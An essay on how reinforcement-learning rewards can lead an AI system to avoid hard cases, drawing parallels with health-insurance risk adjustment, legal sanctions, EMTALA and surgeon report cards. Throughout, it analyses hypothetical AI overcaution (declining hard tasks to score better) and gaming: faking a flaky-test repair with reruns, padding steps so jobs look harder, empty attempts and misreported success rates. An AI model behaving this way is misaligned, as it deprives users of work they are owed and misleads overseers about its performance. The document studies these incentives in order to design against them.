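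$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If one attempt in eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The average size of the advantages in the group is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of attempts that are right. This peaks at *p* = 0.5 and falls towards zero at both ends. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call it the effective weight of a task.

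The weights in several variants of GRPO also peak at *p* = 0.5. RLOO and Dr. GRPO do not divide by the spread of rewards within the group, so their effective weight is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls faster on either side of the peak. In *DARO*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) derive the same curve for LIPO, which divides by the spread across a whole batch of tasks. DAPO keeps GRPO's curve but discards groups in which every attempt had the same result. The table compares these methods with four alternatives that Heckel and colleagues tested, which have names ending in "-R". Each row is scaled so that the weight at *p* = 0.5 is 1.

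| Method | Effective weight | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, DAPO | √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| RLOO, Dr. GRPO, LIPO | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.36 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Uniform-R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plateau-R | ½ below *p* = 0.5, then as GRPO | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sqrt-R | √(1 − *p*) | 0.45 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Linear-R | 1 − *p* | 0.20 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.90 |

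The 30 hard cases in the worked example, with *p* at 0.4, get almost the full weight under GRPO. The bias matters for much harder cases, where a second problem makes it worse. As in the abstention trap, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical results. When *p* is 0.05, all eight attempts at a case fail 66% of the time, and doubling the number of attempts to 16 only lowers this to 44%. Easy cases lose their signal too (at *p* = 0.9, all eight attempts succeed 43% of the time), but the model has little left to learn from them.

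GRPO's emphasis on tasks of middling difficulty has some justification. In a simplified mathematical model, Heckel and colleagues assume that the success rate *p* rises at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)ω(*p*), where ω is a multiplier that the developer chooses for each level of difficulty. If the total of ω is fixed, GRPO's weighting reaches a target success rate in the fewest training updates. But generating attempts also takes compute, and one success takes about 1/*p* attempts, or 20 at *p* = 0.05. When the researchers accounted for that compute, the best weighting was Sqrt-R, which gives the hardest tasks the most weight.

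### What reweighting achieved

The benefit of extra weight on hard tasks depends on how good the model already is. Heckel and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model that started at about 2.5% correct, on multiplication and on puzzles that involve building a target number from a given set of numbers. All the methods improved at a similar pace for the first 150 to 200 steps. GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-R then levelled off at about 74%, while Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R reached about 80%. Many puzzles still had a very low success rate at that stage, and GRPO gave them little weight.

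Part of the improvement came from groups in which every attempt failed. GRPO ignores these groups, but Linear-R gives each failed attempt an advantage of −1, which pushes the model away from those attempts. When the researchers made Plateau-R ignore such groups, training became less stable and accuracy fell, though it stayed above GRPO's. A base version of Llama-3.1-8B solved only 1.3% of school mathematics problems before training, so nearly every group contained only failures, and these groups dominated training. The researchers had to ignore them for the first 50 to 100 steps, and Plateau-R ended only slightly ahead of GRPO.

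For two models that already reasoned well, the choice of weights made no noticeable difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, rose from 38% to between 53% and 56% with every method. Late in that training, almost no problems had a success rate that was low but above zero, so the extra weight had little to act on. Companies that sell AI systems usually start this stage of training from a capable model, which suggests they would gain less from reweighting than the puzzle results imply. The exception would be a company training on tasks its model still nearly always fails.

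None of these experiments rewarded the model for declining. This matters when every attempt in a group fails, because training the model away from those attempts makes every other response more likely. That could include a better method or, if the model is able to refuse, a refusal.

#### Learning the weights during training

Zhou and colleagues argue that no fixed curve suits every model. They grouped tasks by how many of eight attempts were right and tracked each group's share of the training loss, the quantity the algorithm minimizes. One level of difficulty always dominated the loss, but which level depended on the model and the stage of training, partly because long answers count for more and hard problems tend to produce longer answers.

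Zhou and colleagues' method, DARO, gives each difficulty level its own weight *w* and learns it along with the model. The total loss is the sum over levels of *wL* − ln *w*, where *L* is the unweighted loss at that level. This is smallest when *w* = 1/*L*, so each level contributes about equally. The unweighted loss is an imperfect measure because, by their formula, it is zero when the right and wrong answers have the same total length, even though the model would still learn from them.

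The researchers trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on seven question sets. Average accuracy rose from 49.4% with GRPO to 50.8% with DARO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 39.6% to 40.6% for its 1.5-billion-parameter version, and from 18.7% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. DARO and DAPO also generated attempts at 384 problems per step and discarded groups of attempts that gave no training signal, so the comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the difficulty weights. For Llama, DAPO alone accounted for 1.6 of the 2.7 points gained.

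The improvement was not concentrated on hard problems either. Llama gained 6.7 points on GSM8K, the easiest set, but lost 1.1 and 0.2 points on two years of AIME, a very difficult competition. The larger Qwen model gained on both AIME sets, while the smaller one gained on one and lost on the other. DARO also gives zero weight to any problem on which all eight attempts fail, so it does not help with those problems.

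### When many easy tests outweigh a few hard ones

A task can contain hard and easy parts, and a model can avoid the hard parts without declining anything. The reward can encourage this, as it does in programming problems, where a scoring program usually runs the model's code against dozens of tests. If the model is rewarded only for passing all of them, every attempt in most groups of attempts at a hard problem fails, and those groups provide no signal. Rewarding the share of tests passed fixes this, but the easy tests then dominate the reward because there are so many of them, a problem that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call cardinality bias in *Beyond Binary*.

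A test from TACO, a collection of programming problems, counted as easy if more than 80% of attempts by the model Qwen3-8B passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy before training.

Suppose a problem has 48 easy tests and two hard ones, each worth one point. One program passes all the easy tests but neither hard one, and scores 48. Another passes both hard tests but fails ten easy ones because of a small mistake, and scores 40. Making each hard test worth three points raises the second program's score only to 44. Also dividing each test's value by the number of tests of similar difficulty gives the hard tests a larger share of the total. The 48 easy tests are then worth one point together and the two hard ones three, so the first program scores 1 and the second about 3.8.

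VeRPO, the method Wang and colleagues propose, makes this correction using a smoothed count of tests with similar pass rates. It also keeps a separate reward for passing every test, so that training still favors complete solutions. Wang and colleagues compared several versions, giving the model up to four tries at each problem. The figures are the percentage of problems solved in each of three problem sets.

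| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing (GRPO) | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Hard tests worth more | 41.6 | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| Hard tests worth more, corrected for number | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus the reward for passing all tests (VeRPO) | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Difficulty weights alone improved results on the Codeforces competition problems but lowered them on the other two sets. The full method gained 8.8 points over GRPO on Codeforces and 3.1 points on average across six benchmarks, though the average gain was only 1.3 points with one try per problem. For most of training, it also cut the share of groups without a signal from 60–70% to under 25%.

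A developer who wants a coding assistant to repair a test that fails once in fifty runs, not just tidy the code around it, faces the same counting problem. If a scoring program gives separate points for tidy names, working imports and a clear summary, those easy items can together outscore the repair, even when the repair earns several times as many points as any one of them.

### Paying relative to the expected result

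Difficulty weights apply to cases the system has already taken. To remove the gain from declining a case, the developer can reward results relative to the average for that kind of case. In the worked example, an attempt earns an average of 0.8 points on an easy case and −0.2 on a hard one. The risk-equalizing payment subtracts those amounts, so both kinds of case then average zero.

| | Easy case | Hard case |
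|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected reward, subtracted from the result | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Payment for a success | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Payment for a failure | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Average payment | 0 | 0 |

Since every case is now worth zero points on average, the system neither gains nor loses by declining the hard ones. Adding a small bonus for each accepted case makes taking them all the higher-scoring choice. At 0.05 points per case, taking all 100 cases earns 5 points and taking only the 70 easy ones earns 3.5. Under the original reward, taking every case earned 50 points and declining the hard ones earned 56.

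Improvement also adds the same reward at every level of *p*. Raising *p* by 0.1 adds 0.2 points per case, whether *p* rises from 0.9 to 1 or from 0.4 to 0.5. The original reward had the same slope, but a system that declined the hard cases gained nothing from improving on them until *p* passed 0.5.

This works only if the expected reward stays fixed while the system improves. If the developer recalculates it after every improvement, the average payment returns to zero and the system gets no lasting reward for improving. The developer could avoid this by calculating the expected reward from a frozen earlier version of the model. The expected reward also has to suit the system. Another company's system with a *p* of 0.3 on the hard cases would lose an average of 0.2 points on each of them under these payments, so a fee of 0.05 would not be enough to make it take them.

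#### What GRPO already equalizes

GRPO already corrects for difficulty among attempts at a single task, because the group average it subtracts estimates the expected reward for that task. But it does not remove the incentive to decline, as the following derivation from the formula shows.

GRPO counts a refusal as one of the attempts in the group and subtracts the same average from every attempt's score. This leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so on a hard case a refusal still scores 0.2 points higher than an average attempt. The risk-equalizing payment subtracts the expected result only when the system takes the case, and is zero for a refusal. If the scoring program applies this payment and the 0.05 fee before GRPO computes its averages, the refusal in the group of 16 attempts gets an advantage of −0.05 instead of +0.20.

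The same applies when a system chooses its own work. Suppose a coding agent can pick an easy or a hard task from a list, and half of its sampled runs pick each. The easy runs earn an average reward of 0.8 and the hard ones −0.2, so the group average is 0.3. GRPO reinforces picking the easy task, because the easy runs average 0.5 above the group average and the hard ones 0.5 below. To remove that incentive, the scoring program has to subtract the expected reward for the chosen task from each run's reward before comparing the runs.

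The closest published training method, *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026), was designed for a different purpose, to obtain a signal from groups of attempts with identical results. It sorts tasks into clusters by meaning and keeps a running average of past rewards in each cluster. The standard for a new attempt blends that average with the current group's average, giving past results more weight when they are numerous and consistent. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but the model has succeeded at 40% of similar tasks. If the two averages have equal weight, the standard is 0.2, and each failure gets an advantage of −0.58, whereas GRPO would give it zero.

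BV-Blend raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average across six mathematics scores from 45.5% under GRPO to 51.7%, with the clearest gains on harder problems. The gain depended heavily on how much weight past results received. When Chang and colleagues always weighted past and current results equally, the average fell to 43.7%, below GRPO's. Tasks with similar wording can also differ in difficulty, so responses to a hard task in an easy cluster are judged against too high a standard. BV-Blend subtracts the same standard from the reward for every response to a task, so it would not remove the incentive to refuse.

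### How health insurance pays for expected cost

Governments have used payments of this kind in health insurance for decades. In the Netherlands, insurers must accept every applicant and can vary premiums only within limits, so without a correction they would lose money on the sick and profit from the healthy. Risk equalization, also called risk adjustment, corrects this by paying each insurer according to the expected cost of its customers. Ellis and Fernandez (2013), in *Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice*, distinguish it from risk sharing, which reimburses part of the actual cost afterwards. Risk sharing weakens an insurer's incentive to work efficiently, because the insurer no longer keeps everything it saves, as it would under pure risk equalization.

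The calculation starts with a regression, a statistical method for finding the payment amounts that best predict each person's spending from indicators such as age, income, past diagnoses and prescribed drugs. *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* (van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues, 2016) explains that ordinary regression makes the average payment for any group with its own indicator equal to that group's average cost. For example, if the formula has an indicator for heart failure, insurers break even on heart failure patients as a group. Ordinary regression doesn't guarantee this for groups without an indicator.

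Van Kleef, van Vliet and Oskam (2023), in *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets*, measured the gaps between predicted and actual costs that remained under the Dutch formula of 2021, one of the most sophisticated in the world. They applied the formula to 2017 spending for almost the whole population, about 17 million people. To find healthy groups that it might have missed, they used earlier spending records, general practitioners' files on 1.3 million patients, and a health survey of 457,000 people. All this information predated the insurance year, so an insurer could in principle have acted on it. They then calculated each group's average predicted cost minus its average actual cost.

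| Healthy group | Share of population | Average cost (euros a year) | Overpayment (euros a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital spending below about 600 euros in each of three years | 53% | 981 | 38 |
| No chronic condition in the practitioner's file | 45% | 961 | 91 |
| No condition of any kind in the practitioner's file | 11% | 548 | 167 |

Without the formula, an insurer would have gained 1,847 euros a year on a person with no recorded condition. The formula cut that by 91%, to 167 euros. But a person without a chronic condition was still worth 165 euros a year more to an insurer than a person with one, and a person who described their health as good was worth 556 euros more than one who did not. These figures measure the incentive to select customers, not how far insurers acted on it, although the researchers cite evidence that Dutch insurers have aimed subsidiary brands at profitable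 groups.

They suggest that the error arises because the list of diseases is incomplete. Some people without any disease indicator have illnesses that the list omits. These people raise the group's average cost, so the formula pays too much for the members who are healthy.

### Errors in the estimate of difficulty

An AI developer would face the same error. Suppose that in the worked example, the scoring program recognizes only 20 of the 30 hard cases and treats the other ten as easy. The 80 cases in the "easy" group then earn 0.675 points on average, and the program subtracts that amount from each. This leaves the 70 truly easy cases at 0.125 points above zero, while each unrecognized hard case loses 0.875.

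A system that can recognize those ten cases now has more reason to decline them. Declining a hard case saved 0.2 points under the original reward, but declining one of these ten now saves 0.825, even after the fee of 0.05. Equalization has made the hard cases that the scoring program recognizes more attractive and the others much less attractive. This happens only if the system can tell cases apart better than the scoring program can.

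Unlike health insurers, developers can measure *p* directly by having a model attempt the same task many times. AWA-RL does this with a version of the model that never declines. But estimates from small samples are noisy. With eight attempts at a case where *p* is 0.4, the estimate is typically off by about 0.17, which changes the expected reward by about 0.35 points, more than the original gain from declining. After deployment, each customer's problem usually arrives only once, so a regulator or customer would have to judge its difficulty from similar cases. Ratings of how demanding a task looks, like those in Anthropic's preference tests, would be a poor substitute because they do not measure *p*.

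#### Making cases look harder

If an AI system can influence the measure of difficulty, it can earn more by making its cases score as harder. The Dutch formula underpaid insurers by about 1,200 euros a year for people who had used home care in the previous year, and by about 900 euros for users of physiotherapy. Adding the use of those services to the formula would have closed the gaps, but the health minister rejected this because it would have rewarded insurers for encouraging unnecessary use. Insurers can also record more diagnoses than their customers' health justifies. The 2016 study cites research that found substantial "upcoding" of this kind in Medicare's privately run plans in the United States.

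For an AI system, the risky indicators of difficulty would be its stated confidence, the number of steps it takes and the number of questions it asks. If the scoring program treats long jobs as hard ones, a coding assistant that takes 40 steps to make a five-step repair is held to a lower standard and gets a higher reward, so training reinforces the extra steps. Measuring difficulty by the model's past failures is less risky during training, because GRPO credits each attempt only with its own reward and so would not reinforce failing now to face a lower standard later. However, a company that reports its own success rates to a regulator could use that strategy.

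One defence is to estimate difficulty before the system handles the case, using information the system cannot change. Another is the constrained regression that Van Kleef and colleagues describe in their 2016 paper. The payment for each person still depends only on the accepted indicators, but the regulator sets the amounts to keep the underpayment for a group the formula omits, such as users of home care, within a chosen limit. It does this by paying more for indicators that are common in that group, such as certain hospital diagnoses. An insurer therefore gains nothing by prescribing more home care, but the payments for other groups become less accurate.

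A developer could adapt this by having independent engineers grade the difficulty of a sample of programming jobs. The developer would use the grades to correct the formula's average reward for hard jobs, but not to set the reward for any single job, so the assistant could not raise its reward by making one job look harder.

### Reckless and empty attempts

A large reward for hard cases can encourage a system to attempt cases it should leave alone. Suppose a developer leaves the penalty for failure at one point but gives *B* points for a success on a hard case. An attempt then raises the expected reward whenever the probability of success, *p*, exceeds 1/(1 + *B*). A reward of 1.5 points makes the system indifferent at *p* = 0.4. At *B* = 19, the system gains from attempting any case with a success probability above 0.05, which produces up to 19 failures for each success, however much harm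 a failure does.

A risk-equalizing payment avoids an excessive bonus, but because it makes every case worth zero to the system on average, it removes good reasons for declining along with bad ones. For example, if a success is worth 1 to a patient and a failure −9, an attempt with *p* at 0.05 is worth −8.5 to the patient on average, yet the system still receives the payment for accepting the case. The payment should therefore apply only to cases where an attempt would help the user on average, with a separate reward for justified abstention in the rest. To identify those cases, the developer needs to estimate the harm from failure as well as *p*.

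The acceptance fee can also reward empty attempts. Under the equalized reward, a system that takes a case and makes no real attempt loses 2*p* points. That loss is 0.8 when *p* is 0.4 but only 0.1 when *p* is 0.05, because the payment already allows for frequent failure. On the harder case, any fee above 0.1 therefore makes an empty attempt score higher than declining. An honest attempt would still earn 0.1 points more than an empty one, but that difference can disappear if the developer also penalizes long answers or computing time.

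Raising the fee to correct one flaw makes the other worse. In the example with ten unrecognized hard cases, the fee would have to exceed 0.875 for the system to accept all ten. At that level, the system could also profit from accepting and deliberately failing any correctly recognized case with a success probability below about 0.44, including the 20 hard cases that the scoring program had priced correctly.

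## The case for sanctions, and their record in the professions

To change the reward, the developer must estimate, before anyone uses the system, how likely it is to succeed at each kind of case and how much harm a failure would do. A regulator, court or customer imposing sanctions after deployment has to judge only the cases that have arisen.

Some of those cases will not have appeared in any training set, and ordinary use can expose avoidance that a scoring program would miss. For example, the coding assistant may have to repair a test that fails once in fifty runs. If it makes the test rerun after a failure, the test reports a fault only when it fails twice in a row, about once in 2,500 runs. A scoring program that ran the test 100 times would detect no fault 96% of the time. But if the fault is in the software itself, users will keep running into it. Some will complain, and the programmer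 can trace the fault back to the fake repair.

Sanctions also don't require anyone to list every form of avoidance in advance. A contract can require a reasonable effort, and a court can decide whether asking a needless question or doing an easier task instead met that standard. The company can choose how to fix the problem, such as by retraining the model, having engineers take over the cases it handles badly, or no longer advertising it for them. Damages also vary with the harm to each user, whereas a single penalty for refusing sets the wrong threshold for either the programmer or the patient.

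### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, with safety regulation, which sets rules in advance. He based the choice on four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run. For AI, regulation could mean ordering developers to train with a particular refusal penalty, while liability would let them choose the method and make them pay for any harm that resulted.

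One argument for liability is that a developer knows more than a regulator about where its system fails. The developer can measure *p* directly, or change the reward and observe the effect. If it has to pay for unjustified refusals, it has a reason to use that knowledge. However, a court needs the same knowledge to tell avoidance from justified abstention, and would have to get much of it from the company it is judging.

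A firm's ability to pay damages matters less for refusals than for accidents. A large developer can easily compensate a programmer for a lost afternoon. A small firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's model might be unable to pay for a patient's injury, and if an award would already bankrupt the firm, a larger one gives it no more reason to take care. But a refusal usually harms the user less than a disastrous attempt, so this problem becomes serious for refusals mainly when penalties have to be many times the harm.

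The hardest test for sanctions against avoidance is whether anyone is likely to sue. A patient injured in an operation knows that something went wrong, but a patient whom the surgeon turned away may have no visible injury and no record of the decision. A programmer who is told that a fault is too obscure to trace may believe it. A user who does sue has to prove a loss, which is difficult on a hard case with *p* at 0.4 because an attempt would probably have failed. A court that asked whether success was more likely than not would reject a claim over any of the 30 hard cases in the worked example, although users lost 12 successes through the refusals. Some courts avoid this result by awarding damages for a lost chance.

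Administrative costs could favour either liability or regulation. Liability costs little when nobody complains, while regulation needs inspectors even at companies that never break the rules. But a lawsuit over one refusal would cost far more than the customer lost from it. Customers could share that cost by suing together, since one investigation of the model could serve them all.

Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accidents that courts handle, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. Avoidance by a coding assistant fits neither group neatly. Each loss is small, but the losses are spread across many people who may never learn of them, as with some kinds of pollution. Shavell's mathematical treatment, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), assumes that regulators know too little about the risk and that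 wrongdoers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Under those assumptions, using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one.

### How large a sanction has to be

A company that expects to escape punishment most of the time has less to fear from a given sanction. If avoiding a case gains it *g* and the chance of being caught is *q*, avoidance stops paying only when the sanction *S* satisfies

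$$S > \frac{g}{q}$$

In the worked example, declining a hard case gains 0.2 points. Assume that the company gains the same amount, on a scale where a success is worth 1. If the authorities catch 5% of avoidance, the sanction must exceed 0.2/0.05 = 4 points to deter it, the value of four successes. A company that declines all 30 hard cases gains 6 points and can expect the authorities to catch it 1.5 times. At 4 points each, the sanctions would exactly cancel its gain. The expected loss per refusal is 0.2 points, the same as with a refusal penalty of 0.2 in training. At a detection rate of 1%, the sanction would have to exceed 20 points.

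The rate can be as low as 5% even if the regulator isn't negligent. This happens if half of the users realize that the system could have helped them, a fifth of those complain, and half of the complaints succeed.

Ordinary damages would fall well short of the amount needed. For the programmer who loses only 0.1 from a failed repair, an attempt at a hard case is worth 0.34 on average, so a court would award 0.34 for a refusal. The company gains 0.2 from each refusal, so these damages would outweigh its gain only if at least 59% of refusals led to an award. If 5% did, the company would expect to pay 0.017 per refusal. To deter it at that rate, a court would need the power to award about twelve times the programmer's loss from the refusal, or a regulator would have to add a fine.

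Such multiples are harder to apply to software than to surgeons. Surgeons make separate decisions, so the authorities can catch some of them each year. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so an investigation may uncover the whole pattern or miss it entirely. If the investigation has a 5% chance of success, the penalty must exceed 20 times the company's total gain from the pattern to deter the company, which may be more than it can pay.

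Larger sanctions also do more harm when they are imposed by mistake. If the authorities wrongly punish 2% of justified abstentions, a sanction of 4 reduces the expected payoff of each one by 0.08. In the worked example, this lowers the threshold for attempting a case from a *p* of 0.5 to 0.46. A sanction of 20 lowers it to 0.3, so the system would attempt some cases in which it fails more than twice for each success, even where failures do serious harm.

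### Duties to accept cases

Barristers in England and Wales, the lawyers who specialize in arguing cases in court, have a rule that directly forbids avoiding cases. The cab-rank rule requires self-employed barristers to take a client, however unpopular the client or the cause, if the work is in their field, they are free and the fee is reasonable. The Council of the Inns of Court's *Sanctions Guidance* (2019), which disciplinary tribunals use, has a separate entry for breaches of the rule. The tribunals can be severe about other misconduct. Legal Futures' *Facing a Bar disciplinary tribunal* (2015) reports that 17 of the 53 tribunals in 2014 ended in disbarment.

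However, barristers are almost never penalised for breaking the cab-rank rule. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the profession's regulators, said in 2023 that the rule had "rarely, if ever, been enforced", according to Legal Futures' *"Relatively straightforward" for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*. The Board thought barristers could avoid unwanted clients fairly easily, because the exemptions depend on facts that clients can seldom check. A client can't normally see a barrister's diary to find out whether the barrister was really busy, and may be unable to challenge a refusal based on the fee.

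Public defiance brought no penalty either. Barristers and other lawyers pledged not to prosecute climate protesters or work on fossil fuel projects, and some of the barristers reported themselves to the Bar Standards Board, which decided not to act, at least until they refused a case. The rule may still influence barristers who regard it as part of their professional duty, but they can hardly be following it out of fear of punishment.

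#### Emergency departments in the United States

Emergency departments have a similar duty, and the authorities do enforce it. Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) in 1986 after hospitals had turned away patients without insurance, a practice known as patient dumping. As Zuabi, Weiss and Langdorf (2016) explain in *Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) 2002-15*, a hospital must examine everyone who comes to its emergency department for care and do what it can to stabilize any emergency condition. It may transfer an unstable patient if another hospital agrees and a physician certifies in writing that the benefits outweigh the risks. A hospital with specialist services must accept patients who need them if it has room. Congress was mainly concerned about patients who could not pay, rather than those who were difficult to treat, but the law forbids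 refusal whatever the reason.

EMTALA addresses the detection problem by creating a record of refusals. CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, requires each emergency department to keep a central log that records who was denied treatment. Under CMS guidance from 2009, a hospital that suspects it has received an improperly transferred patient must report the transfer within 72 hours, whereas there is no comparable witness when a barrister turns down a case by claiming to be busy.

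Courts also judge an examination without estimating how likely the patient was to recover, by asking whether the hospital examined this patient as it would examine others with similar symptoms. A court could likewise ask whether an AI system handled a hard case as thoroughly as similar cases. When a physician reviews a transfer for CMS, a bad outcome counts on the review form as a warning sign, not as proof that the hospital failed to stabilize the patient.

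Even with these advantages, few violations lead to a fine. Zuabi and colleagues combined CMS figures for 2004–2015 with the settlements published for 2002–2015, so the last row of this table covers a slightly longer period.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 6,316 |
| Investigations | 6,035 |
| Investigations that found a violation | 2,436 |
| Settlements with a payment | 192 |

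Only 7.9% of confirmed violations led to a payment. Hospitals paid an average of 33,435 dollars per settlement, and the eight physicians who settled paid an average of 25,625. A hospital's expected payment was therefore about 2,600 dollars per confirmed violation. Even if every settlement had been for 50,000 dollars, the maximum per violation at the time, it would have been only about 3,900. A hospital that saved more than that by turning a patient away would still have gained financially, even without counting unreported violations. With about 14 settlements a year among more than 4,000 hospitals, an average hospital could expect one roughly every 290 years.

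Hospitals that violate the law can face more than fines. Patients can sue them, and the government can exclude them from Medicare, although Zuabi and colleagues found no exclusions among the published settlements. They also report that the law's requirements became accepted standards of practice, which patients can cite in malpractice suits against physicians. Terp, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Penalties for Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act Violations Involving Obstetrical Emergencies* that more than a quarter of American hospitals received a citation between 2005 and 2014, and they describe the law as actively enforced. Congress's audit office, however, has called the enforcement of fines inconsistent and weak.

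The maximum fine rose to 103,139 dollars in 2016, but the number of settlements fell from 24 in 2002 to 10 in 2018. Hospitals may have been turning away fewer patients, or the government may have been punishing fewer violations. Neither study counts how many patients hospitals turned away before and after the law, so the penalty figures can't show how much avoidance the law prevented.

Recent settlements are larger. Ten that the federal health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS-OIG) announced between July 2025 and July 2026 range from $40,000 to $350,000. HHS-OIG's *Merit Health Central Hospital Agreed to Pay $350,000* (2026) reports the largest. According to The HIPAA Journal, that case concerned fourteen patients, which works out to $25,000 each. They had come to the hospital more than a decade earlier, and a related lawsuit had delayed the penalty. Over a period that long, an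 AI company might have replaced its model many times.

In one of the ten cases, the penalty was for outright refusal. In HHS-OIG's *Flowers Hospital Agreed to Pay $150,000* (2025), the government alleged that an Alabama hospital had failed to accept appropriate transfers in May 2021. Other hospitals had sent patients away less openly. Of the 39 settlements involving childbirth and other obstetric emergencies that Terp and colleagues examined, 15 describe staff directing a pregnant woman to another hospital, usually by private car. An assistant does something similar when it answers a hard request by recommending a senior engineer, although a woman in labour may not have time to make the journey.

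EMTALA also caused displacement, in which avoidance shifts from a form that the authorities penalize to one that they don't. The duty to treat applied to specialists such as surgeons when they were on call for the emergency department, so some stopped going on call. Zuabi and colleagues cite surveys of Californian hospitals that found a decline in specialist cover between 2000 and 2006, with the EMTALA duty an important cause. In November 2003, CMS relaxed the rules on which specialists a hospital had to have on call, and surgical specialists soon began to disappear from the schedules. Hospitals then transferred patients to university and public hospitals, often lawfully, because the specialists the patients needed were no longer available.

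### What report cards did to heart surgery

A sanction can also encourage avoidance, and the best-studied example is the public report card on surgeons. New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. A bad result could damage a surgeon's reputation and drive away patients, but refusing to operate did not count against anyone.

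Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effects of report cards in New York and Pennsylvania using the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in those two states after report cards began with the change over the same period in states without them. This removes trends common to all states, such as the spread of bypass surgery to healthier patients, but it assumes that nothing else affecting heart patients changed only in New York and Pennsylvania at that time.

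The researchers needed a group of patients that surgeons could not shape by choosing whom to treat. They used people admitted with a heart attack, who are usually taken to the nearest available hospital because it is an emergency. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can decline it. The researchers measured how ill patients had been by hospital spending on them in the year before admission.

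Between 1990 and 1994, that earlier spending fell by 7% for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and stayed flat in the other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states, 8.5% and 9.4%. Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania had become healthier even though the two states' populations had not. The table shows the main effects that Dranove and colleagues attribute to report cards. The ranges mostly reflect two assumptions about when the New York report cards began to affect decisions. "Sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack.

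| Measure | Estimated effect | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hospital spending of bypass patients | −3.9% to −5.3% | – |
| Heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year | +0.6 to +0.9 points | 13.1% |
| Sicker patients who had angioplasty within a year | −1.5 to −1.7 points | 8.8% |
| Sicker patients readmitted with heart failure | about +2 points | 9.4% |
| Sicker patients who had another heart attack | +0.4 to +0.5 points | 5.5% |

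All the additional bypass operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients received less angioplasty, an alternative that widens the artery from inside, and suffered more complications. Under one of the two assumptions about timing, their death rate also rose by 0.8 percentage points. Average hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4%, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with three neighbouring states.

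Among patients who had surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, so anyone who looked only at that group would have reached the opposite conclusion. The fall agrees with earlier studies that credited the New York report card with dramatic improvements. Dranove and colleagues attribute it to the choice of healthier patients for surgery. The system in the worked example improves its record in the same way, by declining hard cases.

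In a 1996 Pennsylvania survey by Schneider and Epstein, cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill. Hospital records show the same shift. Without them the survey would be weak evidence, since surgeons who disliked the report cards had a reason to exaggerate.

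Part of the change was useful, because teaching hospitals, which the researchers treat as a rough indicator of higher quality, took a growing share of the sicker heart attack patients. A surgeon who sends a difficult patient to a better surgeon is not avoiding the case at the patient's expense. The overall results were still worse for sicker patients, but the study covers at most the first four years of the programmes. Over a longer period, poor surgeons might improve or leave the profession, and the researchers warn against reading their results too negatively.

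#### Whether risk adjustment protects surgeons

Supporters of report cards reply that surgeons have no need to avoid severely ill patients if the published figures adjust for how ill the patients were. Normand and Shahian (2007) describe the usual method in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of death from conditions recorded before the operation. Analysts add up these risks to get the expected number of deaths, divide the actual number by the expected number, and multiply by the state's average death rate.

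For example, two surgeons each operate on 100 patients and lose two. The first surgeon had 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk, so the model predicted 2.8 deaths. The second surgeon's patients all had a 1% risk, so the model predicted one death. If the state average is 3%, the first surgeon's adjusted rate is 2.1% and the second's is 6%. The surgeon who took the hard cases has a much better adjusted rate, which is fair. The risk-equalizing payment rests on the same principle.

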